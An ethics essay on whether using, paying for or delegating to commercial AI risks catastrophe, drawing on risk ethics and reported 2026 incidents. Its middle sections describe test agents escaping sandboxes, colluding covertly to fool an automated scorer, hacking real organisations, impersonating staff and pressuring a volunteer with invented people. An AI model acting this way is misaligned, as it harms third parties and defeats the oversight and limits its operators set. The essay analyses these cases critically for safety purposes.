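People often justify everyday risks partly by promising to compensate anyone they harm. Drivers carry insurance, and a factory that floods a field can pay the farmer. Extinction would leave nobody to pay or be paid. *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* defends the principle that it is wrong to risk a reparable harm greater than anyone could realistically repair. We can't extend this into a ban on risking any irreparable harm, because that would rule out using a toaster, which could start a fatal fire. But someone who risks extinction lacks a justification that drivers and factory owners have. Much the same is true of someone who risks the collapse of civilisation, since probably nobody could compensate the survivors.

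The people exposed to a catastrophic risk also haven't consented to it. Shrader-Frechette (1998), in *Risk*, observes that people tend to choose individual risks, such as a fatty diet, more freely than societal ones. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the statistician Olle Häggström (2025) doubts that informed consent in the medical sense could work for risks to everyone, because a veto for each person would stop every large project, while anything less would leave people unable to opt out. He asks for democratic consent instead. An election in one country wouldn't cover foreigners or children, but it would at least involve people other than those who expect to profit.

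Extinction would also prevent future people from existing. Häggström cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth. If we count them, a one in a million chance of extinction means an expected loss of 10 billion lives, compared with 8,000 if we count only the eight billion people alive now. Whether hypothetical people should count is controversial, and Häggström himself has come to think of them as an impractical detour. The danger to people who already exist seems to him reason enough without them.

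One reply is that tiny probabilities shouldn't dominate every decision, a common reaction to Pascal's Wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to live as a believer. Häggström points out that crossing a street has some chance of starting a global catastrophe, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start the First World War. He would put the chance above 10⁻³⁰. With a large enough estimate of future lives, even that comes to trillions of expected deaths. Refusing to count expected deaths doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. *The paralysis argument* (Mogensen and MacAskill, 2021) argues that ordinary acts have such large and unforeseeable long-run effects that a standard constraint against doing harm would require us to do as little as possible.

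The reply seems right about crossing streets. Staying at home could also start a catastrophe, and nobody has any idea which is more likely to. The reply is much less convincing about Compton's limit. Three in a million is not an absurdly small probability, and the physicists had a specific mechanism in mind by which the test could cause the disaster. In a case like that, expected deaths should count heavily.

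### Whether to believe a reassuring number

Critics had a similar worry about a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States. They feared it might produce a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would convert the matter around it until it had consumed the Earth. Two groups of physicists answered that cosmic rays have been causing comparable collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars. They used this evidence to derive upper bounds on the risk.

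One group's main bound on the risk was one in 50 million over ten years of running, which it called safe. Kent multiplied this by a world population of six billion and got as many as 120 expected deaths. The other group's most conservative bound, one in 100,000, gave up to 60,000 expected deaths. The first group had even said that the collider would be safe to run for 500 million years. That is 50 million ten-year runs, each with a risk of up to one in 50 million, so its bound allowed a more than even chance that the collider would destroy the Earth at some point.

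These were upper bounds, and the true risk may have been zero. The group with the higher bound thought theoretical arguments ruled out a catastrophe, and Kent didn't claim the collider was dangerous. He objected that scientists were deciding case by case what risk was acceptable, without a standard agreed beforehand. He derived a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ a year from existing policy on radiation hazards, even when he placed no value on future generations. Compton's limit was three billion times higher, though it was for a single test in wartime.

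It is doubtful whether any argument can establish a probability as low as Kent's limit. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety report gives the probability of catastrophe on the assumption that its own argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the soundness of the argument, the probability we need is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

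Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. Its argument looks solid, but it has a one in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and if it does, the chance of catastrophe is one in 1,000. The total risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

A one in 1,000 chance of a flaw is hardly pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if they all received the scrutiny that the top ones do. The chance of disaster *given* a flaw is much harder to estimate, and the result depends heavily on it. Plenty of flawed arguments have true conclusions, and someone who puts that chance at one in a billion gets the report's original figure. So the formula doesn't show that the collider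 was dangerous, but it does give good reason to want several independent arguments for its safety. It also makes some reassurances pointless. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke at an Oxford conference of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, but no argument is reliable enough to support a figure that low.

For research on pandemic viruses there is at least a record of accidents. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* mentions more than 50 documented accidental exposures to dangerous pathogens between 1975 and 2016, including outbreaks of smallpox and SARS connected with laboratories. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby used infection data from high-security laboratories to estimate the risk of creating new pandemic strains. *Gain-of-Function Research* reports their result as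 a 0.01 to 0.1 per cent chance of a pandemic for each laboratory-year, with between 2 million and 1.4 billion deaths if it happened. The expected toll was 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. (The lowest probability and the lowest death toll actually multiply to 200, so the bottom of the range seems to use the higher probability.)

Ron Fouchier, who did such research on bird flu, used the same data but took account of his own special precautions, and concluded that a laboratory would cause a pandemic once in 33 billion years. An average for all laboratories may overstate the risk at a careful one, but the bottom of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range is more than three million times higher than his estimate. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that he overlooked something and that the true risk is 0.01 per cent a year. The probability of a pandemic is then about one in a million a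 year, and the expected toll is between 2 and 1,400 deaths a year. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports a later estimate by Gryphon Scientific, which put the annual chance of an accidental pandemic from all such research in the United States at 0.002 to 0.1 per cent. This also makes Fouchier's figure look far too low.

Two expected deaths a year might be acceptable for a vaccine that saves thousands of people, but a million would not be, on almost any view. When estimates of expected deaths range this widely, the strongest moral objection to an experiment is often that safer work would give the same benefits, because that objection holds at either end of the range.

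### Häggström's taxi

Häggström raises the same problem about releasing AI models. He asks the reader to imagine sitting in a taxi with two close relatives as a bridge ahead begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. No sane passenger would agree. He compares this with the choice Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, faced in August 2025 about whether to release a new model, GPT-5. The model would be useful to millions of people, but there was a risk that it would try to take control of the world and perhaps kill everybody.

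Häggström lists three differences. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability that GPT-5 will cause a catastrophe, the stakes are far greater, and the taxi driver asked his passengers first. He thinks each is a reason for Altman to be even more careful than the driver. That seems right about asking permission but is less clear about the other two, since a popular AI model could do much more good than saving five minutes in a taxi, and an unknown probability might be far below 1 per cent.

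If the probability of catastrophe is one in a million, the expected toll is the 8,000 deaths mentioned above. Häggström thinks this deserves very serious weight, but because of the difficulties with Pascal's Wager he won't call the release wrong on that basis alone. His argument relies on a much larger risk, which he currently puts well into double-digit percentages. He says developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model. He doesn't believe their tests can show this, because no finite set of tests covers everything a model may encounter and a clever enough model could hide its abilities. However, a double-digit figure is easier to believe about the whole course of AI development than about one release, and the comparison with the taxi works only if the single release is that risky.

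The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest extinction risk he would accept from AI his "Faust parameter", and sets it at 2 per cent, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a number to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2 per cent risk of extinction, humanity would have less than a 50 per cent chance of surviving 35 releases.

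OpenAI did release GPT-5 that month, and no such disaster followed. That doesn't show the decision was right. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone sends a very heavy load over a bridge that has a 50 per cent chance of collapsing. The bridge holds, but most people would still think sending the load was wrong.

Much of this doesn't apply to a user. Altman decided whether GPT-5 would be available to the public. A user makes no such decision, and most of the danger Häggström describes exists whether or not she uses the model. She is responsible only for the danger her own use adds. If it adds none, the reckless release doesn't make her use reckless, although paying for GPT-5 may be objectionable on other grounds.

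If her use does add something, the case against her is much like the case against the driver. She hasn't asked the people she endangers, and saving half an hour is hardly a better excuse than saving five minutes. The probability wouldn't have to be large. A request that raised the chance of human extinction by one in a billion would have an expected harm of eight deaths, and if there were good grounds for that estimate, help with a spreadsheet couldn't justify it. Häggström's point about accumulating risk also applies to a person who makes such requests every day. (Whether she should count what millions of other users do is a separate problem.)

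His demand for proof of safety applies here only in part. An ordinary user can't test a model for dangerous abilities, so she has to rely on what the developer and outside testers report and allow for the chance that they are mistaken. She also can't reasonably be expected to prove that every question she asks is harmless, since nobody could prove that even about everyday acts. The demand should apply only when she has a specific reason to think a particular use could end in disaster. She might have one if she lets an AI agent run laboratory equipment unsupervised, but not if she asks for a recipe.

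## Whether using a commercial AI system today could itself cause a catastrophe

When Brendan Long wrote in May 2023 that the catastrophe condition did not "currently" hold, ChatGPT was mainly a program that answered questions. OpenAI and its competitors now also sell agents that work for hours at a time, and during 2026 several agents being tested by their developers broke into real companies' computers. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if people misuse AI or let it act with a high degree of autonomy. Long's judgment may still be right, but it needs checking against this evidence.

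Whether using a commercial AI system could cause a catastrophe depends largely on how much the user leaves to the system. A user who leaves an agent running overnight with an open internet connection has very little control over what follows, unlike one who reads an answer and then decides what to do. Deliberate misuse and running a model without its developer's usual filters each need separate treatment.

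### Asking a chatbot a question

A person who asks a chatbot for a recipe couldn't cause a catastrophe by acting on the answer, even if it were badly wrong. A few people, such as an engineer at a nuclear power station, could cause one by following bad advice, but they have a duty to check advice from any source. Long imagined a different danger, that the wrong question would lead the chatbot itself to cause a catastrophe. To do that, the model would need some way to act outside the conversation. Many chat products now search the web or run small programs before they reply, which makes them partly agents, but these tools usually let them change very little.

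People have also asked chatbots an enormous number of questions without a catastrophe. Suppose 1.2 billion people use chatbots every week, and each does so ten times. (Both numbers are assumptions.) That makes 1.2 billion × 10 × 52 = 624 billion uses a year. If each use had the same independent probability *p* of causing a catastrophe, the chance of a whole year without one would be (1 − *p*) raised to the power of 624 billion. That chance falls to 5 per cent when

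*p* ≈ 3 / 624,000,000,000 ≈ 0.000000000005

or about 5 in a trillion. With any higher probability, a year without a catastrophe would have been less than 5 per cent likely, so statisticians would call this a 95 per cent upper limit. If the catastrophe killed all eight billion people, one use would have an expected harm of at most 0.04 deaths.

By that figure, somebody who used a chatbot ten times a week could be responsible for up to 20 expected deaths a year, which no amount of help with emails would justify. But this is only an upper bound, like the physicists' figures for the Brookhaven collider. The better reason to think that ordinary questions are safe is that nobody has described a plausible way for one to cause a catastrophe.

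The calculation also assumes that every use is alike. A year of recipes and emails is weak evidence about the risk of a rare request for help with a dangerous virus, or of an agent with access to a company's network. A new model has almost no record of its own. After a million uses without a catastrophe, the same formula gives an upper limit of three in a million per use, the limit Compton reportedly set for the first atomic bomb test. If the catastrophe killed everyone alive today, that would mean up to 24,000 expected deaths per use. Some harms also take time to appear. If a chatbot helped somebody start work on a weapon last month, last year's record doesn't include the result.

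The record of past use can't limit the probability of extinction in the way it limits the probability of a disaster with survivors, because anyone alive to check the record will find that no extinction has happened, however large the risk was. For a disaster that killed a million people, the calculation works and gives at most 0.000005 expected deaths per use. The absence of smaller disasters is some indirect evidence against a risk of extinction, since a technology that could kill everyone would probably have caused smaller disasters first. But it might not have, especially if the danger came from a system capable enough to wait until it could succeed.

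On present evidence, then, asking a chatbot an ordinary question is not a catastrophic use. The remaining risk is the same kind we take when making toast.

### What agents did in the developers' tests

The most serious incident of 2026 began in a test of how well OpenAI's models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the models ran as agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to keep them off the internet and, in this test, away from each other. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that OpenAI's models had never solved. Agents that were stuck found a way to leave each other messages in a shared storage system, and then to reach the internet through it. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

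Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. They recognised that the attack was outside their task but went ahead. The attack didn't help them, because OpenAI's scorer did not make the check they were trying to get round.

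OpenAI had reduced the safeguards for this test, and most of the activity came from a research model that it had not released. The agents that drove the attack also used an exceptional amount of computation. These conditions are very different from a customer asking one agent to book a trip. The attackers obtained some private data and many passwords and access keys, but OpenAI said that its customers' data were unaffected. Still, OpenAI did not notice the suspicious activity until 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face, and it called the incident a "warning shot". One of the outside investigators suggested in a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it might be the last warning we get.

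Anthropic reviewed its own tests after OpenAI's disclosure. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 runs, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of a total of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left them with access. One model carried on after recognising that its target was real. Another, Mythos 5, convinced itself again that everything was simulated, and published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. The third stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic says that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked these actions. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* counts four such incidents that Anthropic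 had disclosed by September.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the British government, found a much higher rate in a smaller set. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a difficult hacking exercise in July. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Nine of the ten runs used Mythos 5, about a fifth of the 43 runs with that model, and the other used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent invented several people and used them to press a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

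AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It stressed that the incident happened "not in ordinary use", and it could not say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. A customer therefore can't use either rate, one in 23,500 or one in twelve, to estimate how often her own agent will misbehave. But the incidents show that an agent can do serious harm while pursuing a task nobody meant to be harmful, so a user's good intentions are weaker evidence of safety with an agent than with a chatbot.

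None of these incidents had effects close to a catastrophe. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* quotes a September warning from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over "the entire internet" and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Because his prediction is about stronger models working in large numbers, it gives a user some reason to reassess the risk when a new model appears, but little reason to think that one of today's agents could do this alone.

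### Incidents since October

The case that came closest to ordinary commercial use happened at Trajectory Labs, an AI safety company that told agents to fetch the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist, and never to give up. On 20 October about 40 of them turned to the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation that publishes the benchmark the problems supposedly came from. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini*, they sent 36,411 requests in three hours and 487 messages, in some of which they claimed to be Epoch staff or engineers. After the two organisations agreed to move the experiment to a copy of the website, several agents kept looking for ways to reach the real one. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* says that the agents accessed no private data.

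Trajectory Labs did not develop the model and was not running a hacking test. Geekweek's *Niewinny asystent?* reports that the agents used Gemini 4 Argon, a Google model released that month, with the safeguards in Google's programming interface switched on. Epoch did not independently verify which model it was. If the report is right, a commercial model's standard safeguards did not prevent the attempts, and the claim that such behaviour needs a laboratory with its filters off is too strong. The instructions were unusual, but an impatient customer could easily write something similar.

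A single user seems to have caused the breach at WorkOS, a company that sells software infrastructure to developers. A security researcher was testing ARTEX, an AI tool that looks for security weaknesses, when, by the researcher's account, the agent left its sandbox. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026) dates the first confirmed access to 25 October. WorkOS noticed it five days later. Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026) reports that the agent had copied customers' names, email addresses and phone numbers, and details of sales and support conversations. The researcher came forward and claimed to have deleted the data without sharing them. WorkOS and an independent firm confirmed that the researcher's tool was responsible, but WorkOS has not explained how it left the sandbox.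 The researcher was running a security test, though, and a person who wants help with a tax return would have no reason to run such a tool.

Other reports since October concern smaller or older events. On 15 October India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, warned that agents being tested by AI developers had reached Indian companies' confidential records. The Indian Express's *IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents* cites an official who called the damage relatively limited. None of the affected companies had noticed. In November OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation authority suffered outages that month. Investigators traced them to ordinary technical faults, according to IBTimes UK, though the US homeland security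 secretary had passed on a suggestion that superintelligence might be to blame.

Some incidents may have gone unreported. The company Manifold Security has collected 59 public cases, from July 2025 to September 2026, in which agents did harm that their operators hadn't intended. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* gives the median delay before disclosure as 70 days. If that holds, most incidents from October and November are not yet public. The undisclosed incidents could well include data breaches but not a catastrophe, since a disaster on the scale of a society would be hard to miss.

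An agent with limited tools, such as one that edits files in a single folder with no internet connection, is about as unlikely to cause a catastrophe as a chatbot. But the limits have to be real. OpenAI and Anthropic both mistakenly believed that their test agents had no internet access.

Leaving an agent alone on the open internet is probably not catastrophic, though this is clearly less certain than it is for chat. There is no good evidence that a single customer's agent could cause a catastrophe today, and the known cases ended in stolen data, fake messages and cleanup. But the record is short, the models change every few months, and the agents in these cases did things their operators had not foreseen.

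### Deliberate misuse

A person who wants to cause a catastrophe may get help from AI at any step, from planning to carrying it out. The evidence is strongest for computer attacks, because criminals already use AI agents for them. Eurasia Review's *The AI Agent That Reads Your Data May Belong To Someone Else* describes a campaign, reported by the security firm GreyNoise in September, in which attackers used AI to exploit weaknesses in print-management software. They compromised at least 440 installations at 395 organisations in 48 countries. At one American high school, an attacker took control of the network's central accounts within seven minutes, but the attackers did not get that far at most of the organisations. The campaign was a large crime, but it fell far short of a catastrophe such as disabling a country's power supply.

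In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first model OpenAI rated Critical for cyber risk, above the High rating of some earlier models. OpenAI limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers and says that the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. The rating therefore doesn't mean that every subscriber can launch a Critical-level attack, but the safety of the public product depends heavily on those refusals, which attackers will try to get round.

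*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial relevant to biological weapons. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience were assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models while attempting laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. Of those with language models, 5.2 per cent completed the core series of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the others. These percentages represent about four and five people, so the trial could not have detected a moderate difference in either direction. The group with language models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. A pooled analysis estimated that this group was 1.4 times as likely as the other to succeed on a typical task, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

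The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn ordinary people into capable virologists. It is not evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026, or about people who already have training. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June 2026, gives more cause for worry about people with training. It says that Mythos 5 without safeguards could give significant help to well-resourced attackers, but Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. This is a developer's assessment of its own product, and it concerns a version the public can't use.

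In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On average, the experts gave AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks a more than 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even with practical precautions. The survey's definition of catastrophe included financial losses above $100 billion as well as more than a million deaths. The estimate covers everyone's actions over five years, so it is of very little use for judging the risk of any one person's request.

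Someone who uses AI to try to kill a large number of people acts wrongly even if the attempt is almost certain to fail. This is the only kind of use for which Long's catastrophe condition could plausibly hold today. A more realistic case is a curious user who tries to talk a chatbot into explaining how to make a pathogen more dangerous, with no intention of using the answer. If she finds a method that works and posts it online, she has given it to people who might use the answer. She should report it to the developer instead. A biology student who asks how viruses infect cells isn't doing anything like this, and the existence of malicious users is no reason for her to stop.

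### Running a model without safeguards

Developers usually protect commercial models in two ways. They train the model to refuse some requests, and they use separate filters and monitoring to catch some of what gets through. Anyone who runs an open-weight model at home doesn't have the developer's filters and monitoring, and may be able to train away the refusals as well. So the person in the first section who moved to an open-weight model to avoid paying a frontier developer may contribute less to the danger, but she also gives up some protection.

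The loss of safeguards hardly matters for recipes and letters, because the answers couldn't do much damage, but it matters more for an agent with internet access. Most of the 2026 incidents happened with some protections reduced or switched off. The Trajectory Labs case suggests that ordinary safeguards don't always work, but they presumably stop some harmful actions. The strength of the model matters too. A small model on a laptop may be unable to break into anything, but OpenAI expects open models to match the abilities its agents showed in July soon.

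Someone who removes the safeguards from a strong model and connects it to the internet takes on the job of containing it, which developers with large security teams did badly in 2026. Unless she can contain it, she shouldn't do this, even for a harmless purpose. Publishing the unprotected version is worse, since she can't choose who downloads it or take it back.

### What a user owes when she delegates to an agent

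The incidents of 2026 give a user a specific reason to be careful that she would not have had a few years ago. At present the reason is mostly that her agent might harm particular people, by stealing their data, deceiving them or damaging their work. None of the three grounds covers this ordinary harm to others. The possibility of something far worse strengthens the reason, and will strengthen it further as agents improve, but she would have a duty to be careful even without it.

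The user's first task is to say what the agent may and may not interact with. AISI had not told its agents to leave real people alone, because it wasn't clear that models trained to behave well needed this instruction. Anthropic thinks its models probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if the instructions had made clear which systems were in scope. A user who asks an agent to find a supplier's price list should add a sentence saying that it must use only public pages and must not log in as anyone else.

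She should also let the agent fail, by telling it to stop and report back when it can't do a task. This removes some of the pressure to cheat. Impossible tasks come up often in these cases. OpenAI found that 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board came from the 198 that no model had ever solved, and the agents at Trajectory Labs had orders never to give up. Telling an agent to succeed no matter what is careless in roughly the same way as telling an ambitious new employee to do so.

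Instructions can fail, so an agent should have no more access than its task needs. An agent that sorts photographs doesn't need the internet, and one that reads email doesn't need permission to send it. A user can give an agent a separate account with few privileges instead of her own passwords. Eurasia Review proposes a stricter rule for organisations that test agents, which is to block every outgoing connection they haven't expressly allowed and to use invented targets. That would be excessive for somebody booking a hotel but is about right for somebody experimenting with a hacking tool. The WorkOS researcher's sandbox evidently didn't meet this standard.

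The user should approve any action that is hard to undo or that affects strangers, such as sending a message, publishing code, deleting records or spending a large sum. For long tasks, checking the log periodically may be enough. An agent left unsupervised overnight with wide access can do several hours of damage before anyone notices, and getting a result slightly faster does not justify that risk.

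If something goes wrong, she should stop the agent, keep the records and tell the people affected what it accessed. The WorkOS researcher came forward. In the Indian cases, the victims learned of the intrusions only because the developers told them, and they could not have protected themselves otherwise.

These duties are lighter for someone who uses a well-known agent with its default limits than for someone who switches the limits off, because the first user can reasonably rely on the developer for much of the model's safety. But she still chooses the task, what the agent can access and whether to supervise it. If she gives an agent broad access that she has no means of supervising, she acts wrongly even if no harm results.

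## What paying for and using AI adds to its developers' capabilities

A user who supervises her agent well may still be helping to pay for a more dangerous successor. A $20-a-month subscription to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, costs $240 a year. Under Brendan Long's resources condition, paying this is objectionable if the money helps Anthropic build something that could cause a catastrophe. Long could only guess at AI companies' finances in 2023, but we can now check some of his guesses against Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public.

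We need to know a developer's *pass-through*, the extra dollars it spends on more capable AI for each extra dollar a customer pays. This can differ from the share of revenue that goes to research. A company might spend a third of its revenue on research but have a pass-through of zero, because when a customer leaves it can use its savings or sell shares instead of cutting research.

### What customers' money pays for

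Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.95 billion on compute (the chips, data centres and power that train and run its models). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates from the filing that serving paying customers cost $2.38 billion and free access to Claude at most $640 million. That leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude, which is about two-thirds of the compute spending and 36 cents for every dollar of revenue. Much of the internal use is probably AI development too, since Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026).

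In an accounting sense, Anthropic's subscribers fund its research. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports operating losses of $693 million for the first half of this year and $567 million for the third quarter. Revenue over those nine months was $33.2 billion, which covered about 96 per cent of the company's costs, including research.

Individual subscribers provide very little of the money, though. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in about $68 billion a year, and $240 is 3.5 billionths of that. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that nearly 12,000 organisations spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic, and that its five largest customers provide about a quarter of its revenue. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in November that businesses now provide most of its revenue too.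 *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness* (Ryan, 2026) puts their earlier share at 30 per cent.

So a person's choices at work may matter far more than her own subscription. If she persuades her employer to spend $100,000 a year on Claude, she brings Anthropic as much revenue as 400 subscribers.

### The argument that a subscription only helps shareholders

We can be more precise about Long's point that the big AI companies are not short of funds. Suppose a company has decided to spend $10 billion on research. It has $6 billion of customer revenue left after other costs, so it raises the other $4 billion by selling new shares. If customers pay one dollar more, it sells one dollar less of shares and still spends $10 billion. Selling fewer shares dilutes the existing owners less, so they keep a slightly larger part of the company. If Anthropic were in this position,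 a subscriber would make its founders and investors a little richer without speeding up any research.

This argument assumes that the research budget doesn't depend on revenue and that investors will buy as many shares as the company wants to sell.

Anthropic fits the second assumption well. According to Mint, it held $112.4 billion in cash at the end of June, compared with the $141.1 billion it had raised since its founding. It listed on Nasdaq on 19 November at $83 a share. The company itself received about $79.4 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) also reports a $26 billion private placement with chipmakers and cloud companies. A year's subscription brings in less than the price of three of the roughly 956 million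 new shares in the public offering.

The first assumption is much more doubtful. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated two days before the listing, proposed selling 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, to raise at most $62.5 billion. Investors were then willing to pay more. A company raising a fixed sum would have sold fewer shares at the higher price, but Anthropic sold more. This suggests that the amount it raises depends on what investors offer as well as on what it needs. It doesn't prove that Anthropic will spend more on research, because the company may only want a bigger reserve.

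Anthropic also has to pay for compute it has already ordered, though reports of the total differ widely. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cites a Reuters figure of at least $518 billion, from an earlier confidential draft, and a MarketWatch estimate of up to $807 billion. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, counted between $542 billion and $567 billion. Anthropic had left the total blank in October, so each outlet added up the contracts it thought relevant. Mint's count, for example, rises from $475 billion to over $750 billion once it includes leased chips. Anthropic gave its own total, $895.4 billion, in an amendment on 2 November. That total excludes some large orders without fixed prices, including $125 billion to $150 billion for chips that Google designed, according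 to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026).

These commitments are almost seven times the $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments that Anthropic held at the end of September. Most of the money will have to come from future customers, or from investors who expect those customers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said early this year that overestimating growth by one year could bankrupt the company. If he is right, Anthropic has to consider revenue when it orders compute. It usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so what customers pay this winter probably affects what it can train in 2028 more than what it trains next month.

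The funding argument is weaker still for OpenAI. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) reports, citing The Information, that the company will burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027. In September, OpenAI hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that by 1 December weak investor interest had led it to seek no more than $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and that it had postponed its listing to the first half of 2027. Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026) reports that it has raised about $11 billion so far.

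A company in that position can't simply replace a lost customer by selling more shares. It could accept a lower price for them, and a company valued at $1.25 trillion is not poor. But OpenAI is closer than Anthropic to the point where losing revenue would force it to cut spending, possibly on research. Long's claim that OpenAI was not short of funds may have been right in 2023, but it is no longer a safe assumption.

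### Investors and lenders

Revenue also helps a company raise money from investors. Arizona Daily Star (2026) reported that in October some investors lowered their valuation of Anthropic from roughly $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion within a week, after the company disclosed some of its finances at an event for investors. Technology shares were falling generally, so the disclosure can't explain the whole drop. But revenue probably contributed, since it is one of the few things about an AI company that an investor can measure.

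Borrowing works similarly. Anthropic has a $15 billion credit line and can draw up to $77 billion more from Amazon, Broadcom and Google in notes that convert into shares. Separate companies have borrowed tens of billions of dollars to buy chips and rent them to Anthropic, with Broadcom guaranteeing debt. Those lenders depend on Anthropic paying its rent for years, so they presumably care how many customers it has.

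An individual subscriber's effect on any of this is much harder to find. PitchBook (2026) estimated that Anthropic's $965 billion valuation in May made sense only if its revenue reached $345–450 billion in 2030. Investors were paying for customers Anthropic didn't have yet, and one more subscriber today is very weak evidence about how many it will have in four years.

### Data, visible demand and habits

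A developer's policy, and often the user's settings, determine whether it trains on her conversations, so this is usually the easiest contribution to stop. The best evidence that such data has value comes from distillation, in which one developer trains its model on the outputs of another's. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) notes that distillation can bring Anthropic revenue, though the company is trying to limit it. Developers wouldn't pay for Claude's answers if they learned nothing from them. But they collect those answers in bulk and choose the questions for training. A few hundred chats about recipes and holiday plans are worth far less, and most resemble conversations the developer already has.

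A record of difficult work is probably more useful for training than a record of simple requests. If a programmer spends an afternoon correcting an agent's mistakes, the log records where the agent failed and what a competent person did instead. A user who wants to contribute as little as possible therefore has more reason to opt out of training when she uses an agent for professional work than when she asks for a recipe.

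Popularity attracts suppliers as well as investors. When Anthropic announced its funding round in May, it said that new investments from the memory-chip makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix would help it expand its compute as demand for Claude grew. The chipmakers would hardly have invested if nobody used Claude. Free users help attract this investment too, because their use shows that people want the product, even if it doesn't yet show that they will pay for it.

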